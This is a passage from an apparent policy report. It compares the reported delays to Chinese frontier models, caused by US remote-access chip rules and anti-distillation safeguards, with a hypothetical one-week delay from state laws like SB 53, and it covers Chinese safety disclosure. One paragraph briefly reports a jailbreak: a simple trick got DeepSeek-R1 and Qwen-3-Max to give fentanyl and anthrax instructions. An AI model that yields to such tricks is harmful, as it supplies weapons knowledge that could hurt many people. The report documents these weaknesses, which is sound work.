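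The count included only specific findings about a named model, such as how often it refused harmful requests. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that a result for a company's main model did not count for its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest would get credit for one release out of eight. The 3.6 percent figure therefore probably understates how often developers publish results for their most important models. Research models affect the figure less. They account for 116 of the 857 releases, and even if none had published results, the share for the 741 product models would be only 4.2 percent.

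The count also doesn't show how much less Chinese developers disclose than American ones. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but they also release small models and minor updates, which might lower their percentages. The count doesn't measure compliance with rules like SB 53 either. Chinese models are probably below that law's threshold, so it would have required a report for few or none of the 857.

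The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results that covered cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. This is more informative than the previous finding because it does not depend on how one counts small models.

Developers may still run such tests privately. DeepSeek says it conducts safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models, according to Arab48. ChinaTalk reports that Z.ai says it uses another company's services to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an anonymous claim that DeepSeek also tests for dangerous capabilities before release but does not disclose the tests. If these accounts are right, Chinese developers already do some of the testing that takes American companies the most time, and avoid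 only the work of publishing the results.

### Heavier regulation or a free hand

Some observers conclude from the approval process that China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that a scientist quoted in *Nature* described DeepSeek's R1 as coming from "the most regulated" AI company in the world. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 safety index gives this view some support. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that the index's reviewers gave the Chinese companies overall grades of D or D-minus, but credited China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, and its voluntary standards, with "stronger baseline accountability" on some measures.

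Others think the rules barely constrain frontier development. The China Media Project got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax with a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. The tests were informal and in English, but both companies had been through the filing process, so approval evidently does not guarantee strong safeguards against such misuse. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese regulators have responded little to weak results on tests of weapons-related risks. People interviewed for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* said that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority.

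Both views are largely right, because they concern different activities. China regulates the launch of a public chatbot much more heavily than California does, while SB 53 deals more directly with catastrophic risks from the largest models. Chinese developers are therefore regulated, but China's approval process does not cancel out any delay from SB 53. A four-month wait to launch a start-up's chatbot in Shanghai does not slow DeepSeek's researchers, who can keep training new models.

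The filing process also has a limited effect on market share. It delays sales in mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots, so the customers a Chinese company loses while it waits will mostly go to other Chinese companies. The filing rules do not apply in the rest of the world, where Chinese and American models compete directly.

This could change, because Chinese officials can already examine a public chatbot before launch and hold it back. According to Bit Wise, they could use this power to govern frontier risks as well as political content. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three ways Beijing might treat a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. It might let the developer release the model with little interference, give access first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep the model secret inside laboratories and the government. The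 second and third options would delay or prevent a public release, but they wouldn't necessarily slow development, since the laboratory could still use the model to build the next one.

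## What has delayed Chinese models

In late 2026 one leading Chinese developer missed its schedule for a new flagship model, and another expected to miss its own. The reported causes are a new American export rule and efforts by American companies to stop others from training on their models' answers. By comparison, a state law might delay an American developer by a few days.

### Two late flagships

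The main account is a Reuters report of November 26, 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times. All its new information about schedules comes from unnamed sources. Two of them said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of the two blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation and said new American limits on computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

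Moonshot's delay is only a forecast so far. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations said Moonshot expects the six-month gap between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. In that case, Kimi K4, which would otherwise be due around January 2027, might not appear until around the middle of that year. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

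Outsiders have only the two sources' word that Z.ai planned GLM-5.5 for November, so they can't independently confirm that it is late. The explanation for the delay comes from one person, and staff might prefer to blame Washington when their company misses a deadline for other reasons. A developer can also keep improving its models while its flagship is late. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. GLM-5.5 would have about three trillion, so if the claim is right, Z.ai's customers have lost little by waiting.

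### The rule on overseas data centers

Since 2022, Nvidia has needed an American license to ship its H100 chips to China. But a Chinese company could rent time on such chips in Malaysia or Indonesia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity as a service "would not be subject to" its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

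A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts this kind of rental. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The rule counts the processing power that a data center outside the United States, or a group of linked ones, provides to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.
2. If the total exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on the chips' peak speed, anyone who knowingly supplies the center with advanced chips needs a license.
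3. The owner of chips that are already installed also needs permission before starting to provide that much computing to such companies.
4. Sellers must find out who the data center's customers are and who owns them. If the center will not say, the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

BIS decides on licenses case by case. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the remote access rule also covers computing used to train models for Chinese companies, so a developer in Beijing can't avoid it by hiring a foreign firm to do the training. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless the recipient is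 American.

The threshold is low for a company that wants to train a flagship model. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, would exceed it. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 758 H100s would take about four months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which SB 53 applies.

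Moonshot reacted within days by dropping a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company had agreed to pay about half the price upfront, compared with a typical 15 percent, and the cluster could have started operating in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Those terms suggest Moonshot badly needed the chips.

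Chinese developers still have some ways to get computing power. The rule's text does not cover data centers inside the United States, according to The National Law Review. Reuters reports that Moonshot is also trying to rent more computing in Europe, though the threshold applies there too. Some banned chips may also reach China itself. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 of these servers. Moonshot disputes the documents on which the report is based. If each server held eight chips, the deal would have covered 256 chips, only slightly more than a foreign data center can provide without a license.

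### Measures against distillation

A developer needs many of a model's answers to distill it. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how to solve a problem as well as the solution. American companies therefore try to detect and block customers who collect answers in bulk, and they hide or obscure their models' reasoning.

Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI reported that it had stopped an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and traced some of it to people with ties to Moonshot, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

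Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. In July it told a Chinese newspaper, National Business Daily, that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Several other Chinese laboratories also deny the accusations against them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind the accusations. But one of Reuters' sources said that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, and that it had started distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Both accounts could be true, since a company can improve its architecture and also distill. The source's account also suggests that safeguards at two American companies will have a limited effect while their rivals' models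 remain easier to copy.

The two causes affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation will probably have an effect sooner, because they interfere with post-training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks. He expects limits on computing power to matter most for pretraining, the long and expensive stage that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities.

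The dates partly support this. The export rule was a week old when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, so it can hardly have caused much of the delay up to then. Safeguards against distillation are the only specific cause anyone has reported for that part of the delay. However, Chan links them mainly to intermediate releases, and Z.ai released one of those, GLM-5.4, while the flagship was late.

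If better safeguards stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models, a late American release would no longer delay Chinese releases as well. The relative slowdown from a state law like SB 53 would then be closer to the full delay it causes American developers.

### Whether Huawei chips can fill the gap

Reuters' source said the computing power available in China could not replace what Moonshot would lose abroad. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors.

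Two reports attribute DeepSeek delays in 2025 to problems with chips. The company postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* gives a different reason for a DeepSeek delay that year: the company feared that it lacked the computing power to serve users quickly.

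Huawei's hardware is still far behind Nvidia's. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 in dense workloads, according to Tom's Hardware. If both figures measure the same kind of arithmetic, Huawei would need 17 or 18 chips to match one R200. More chips can make up for slower ones, but China's industry struggles to supply enough computing power for training, and a larger cluster has more parts that can fail during a long run.

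Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs with performance close to that of leading Western developers. Chan expects the gap with the best American models to widen at first, but thinks the change could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions in the longer term. Both views imply that the delays could be long but might not be permanent.

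### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the current lag run from about three to seven months, depending on the models compared. Epoch AI converted the difference in capability between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 into a gap of six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware says newer American models have probably widened that gap and suggests it could reach nine months, but gives no source for that number. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. Its estimate covers open models from any country, but the best of them are Chinese. Leads of four and seven months are therefore reasonable cases to test.

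### One week compared with several months

If a state law delayed every American frontier release by one week, a four-month American lead (about 122 days) would shrink by 5.7 percent and a seven-month lead (about 213 days) by 3.3 percent. The one-week figure is hypothetical, since no one has measured the actual delay.

The table sets that week beside the reported Chinese delays. For GLM-5.5, it counts from the end of November to the beginning and end of the first quarter of 2027:

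| Delay | Days | Compared with a four-month lead | Compared with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical state law, each American release | 7 | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.5, released on January 1 | 32 | 26% | 15% |
| GLM-5.5, released on March 31 | 121 | 99% | 57% |
| Moonshot's interval growing from 6 to 12 months | 183 | 150% | 86% |

Even the shortest of these Chinese delays is more than four times as long as the one-week American delay, and Moonshot's would be 26 times as long. The pauses that American developers imposed on themselves in 2026, some of which lasted weeks, were also longer than that one-week delay.

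The difference grows if the delays repeat. Delaying every American release by a week shortens the lead by one week in total, provided work on the next model continues in the meantime. But if the time between Moonshot's flagship releases doubled, it would release two in two years instead of four. A chip shortage also slows training, not just the release.

But these percentages do not show how much the national gap would change. If Moonshot is late and DeepSeek is on time, China's best model might improve nearly on schedule. Developers also release smaller updates between flagships. Suppose the export rule and the safeguards together set back China's best model by only 30 days. A seven-month American lead would grow from 213 to 243 days. A one-week delay to American models under state law would then reduce it to 236 days, still 23 more than before.

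A supporter of the race argument could accept all these numbers and still oppose the state laws. Export controls do not depend on SB 53, so the United States could keep the controls, repeal the law and have the full 243 days. The comparison shows that a one-week delay would be small relative to the other factors affecting the race, but not that the delay is zero or worth accepting.

A small delay would also matter more if the lead were short. A one-week delay would use up half of a two-week lead and all of a one-week lead. A much stricter law could matter even with today's lead. If a ban on "unreasonable" risks, like the one in SB 1047, led a cautious company to test each model for another 30 days, the delay would use up a quarter of a four-month lead and 14 percent of a seven-month one.

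The lead depends partly on policies that could change. In 2025 the White House reversed a restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, as Mint reported. The November rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027. BIS could also grant enough licenses to keep Moonshot's overseas computing running. If Washington relaxed the rule or Huawei's chips improved quickly, the Chinese delays would shrink, while any delay from a state law would continue until legislators changed the law.
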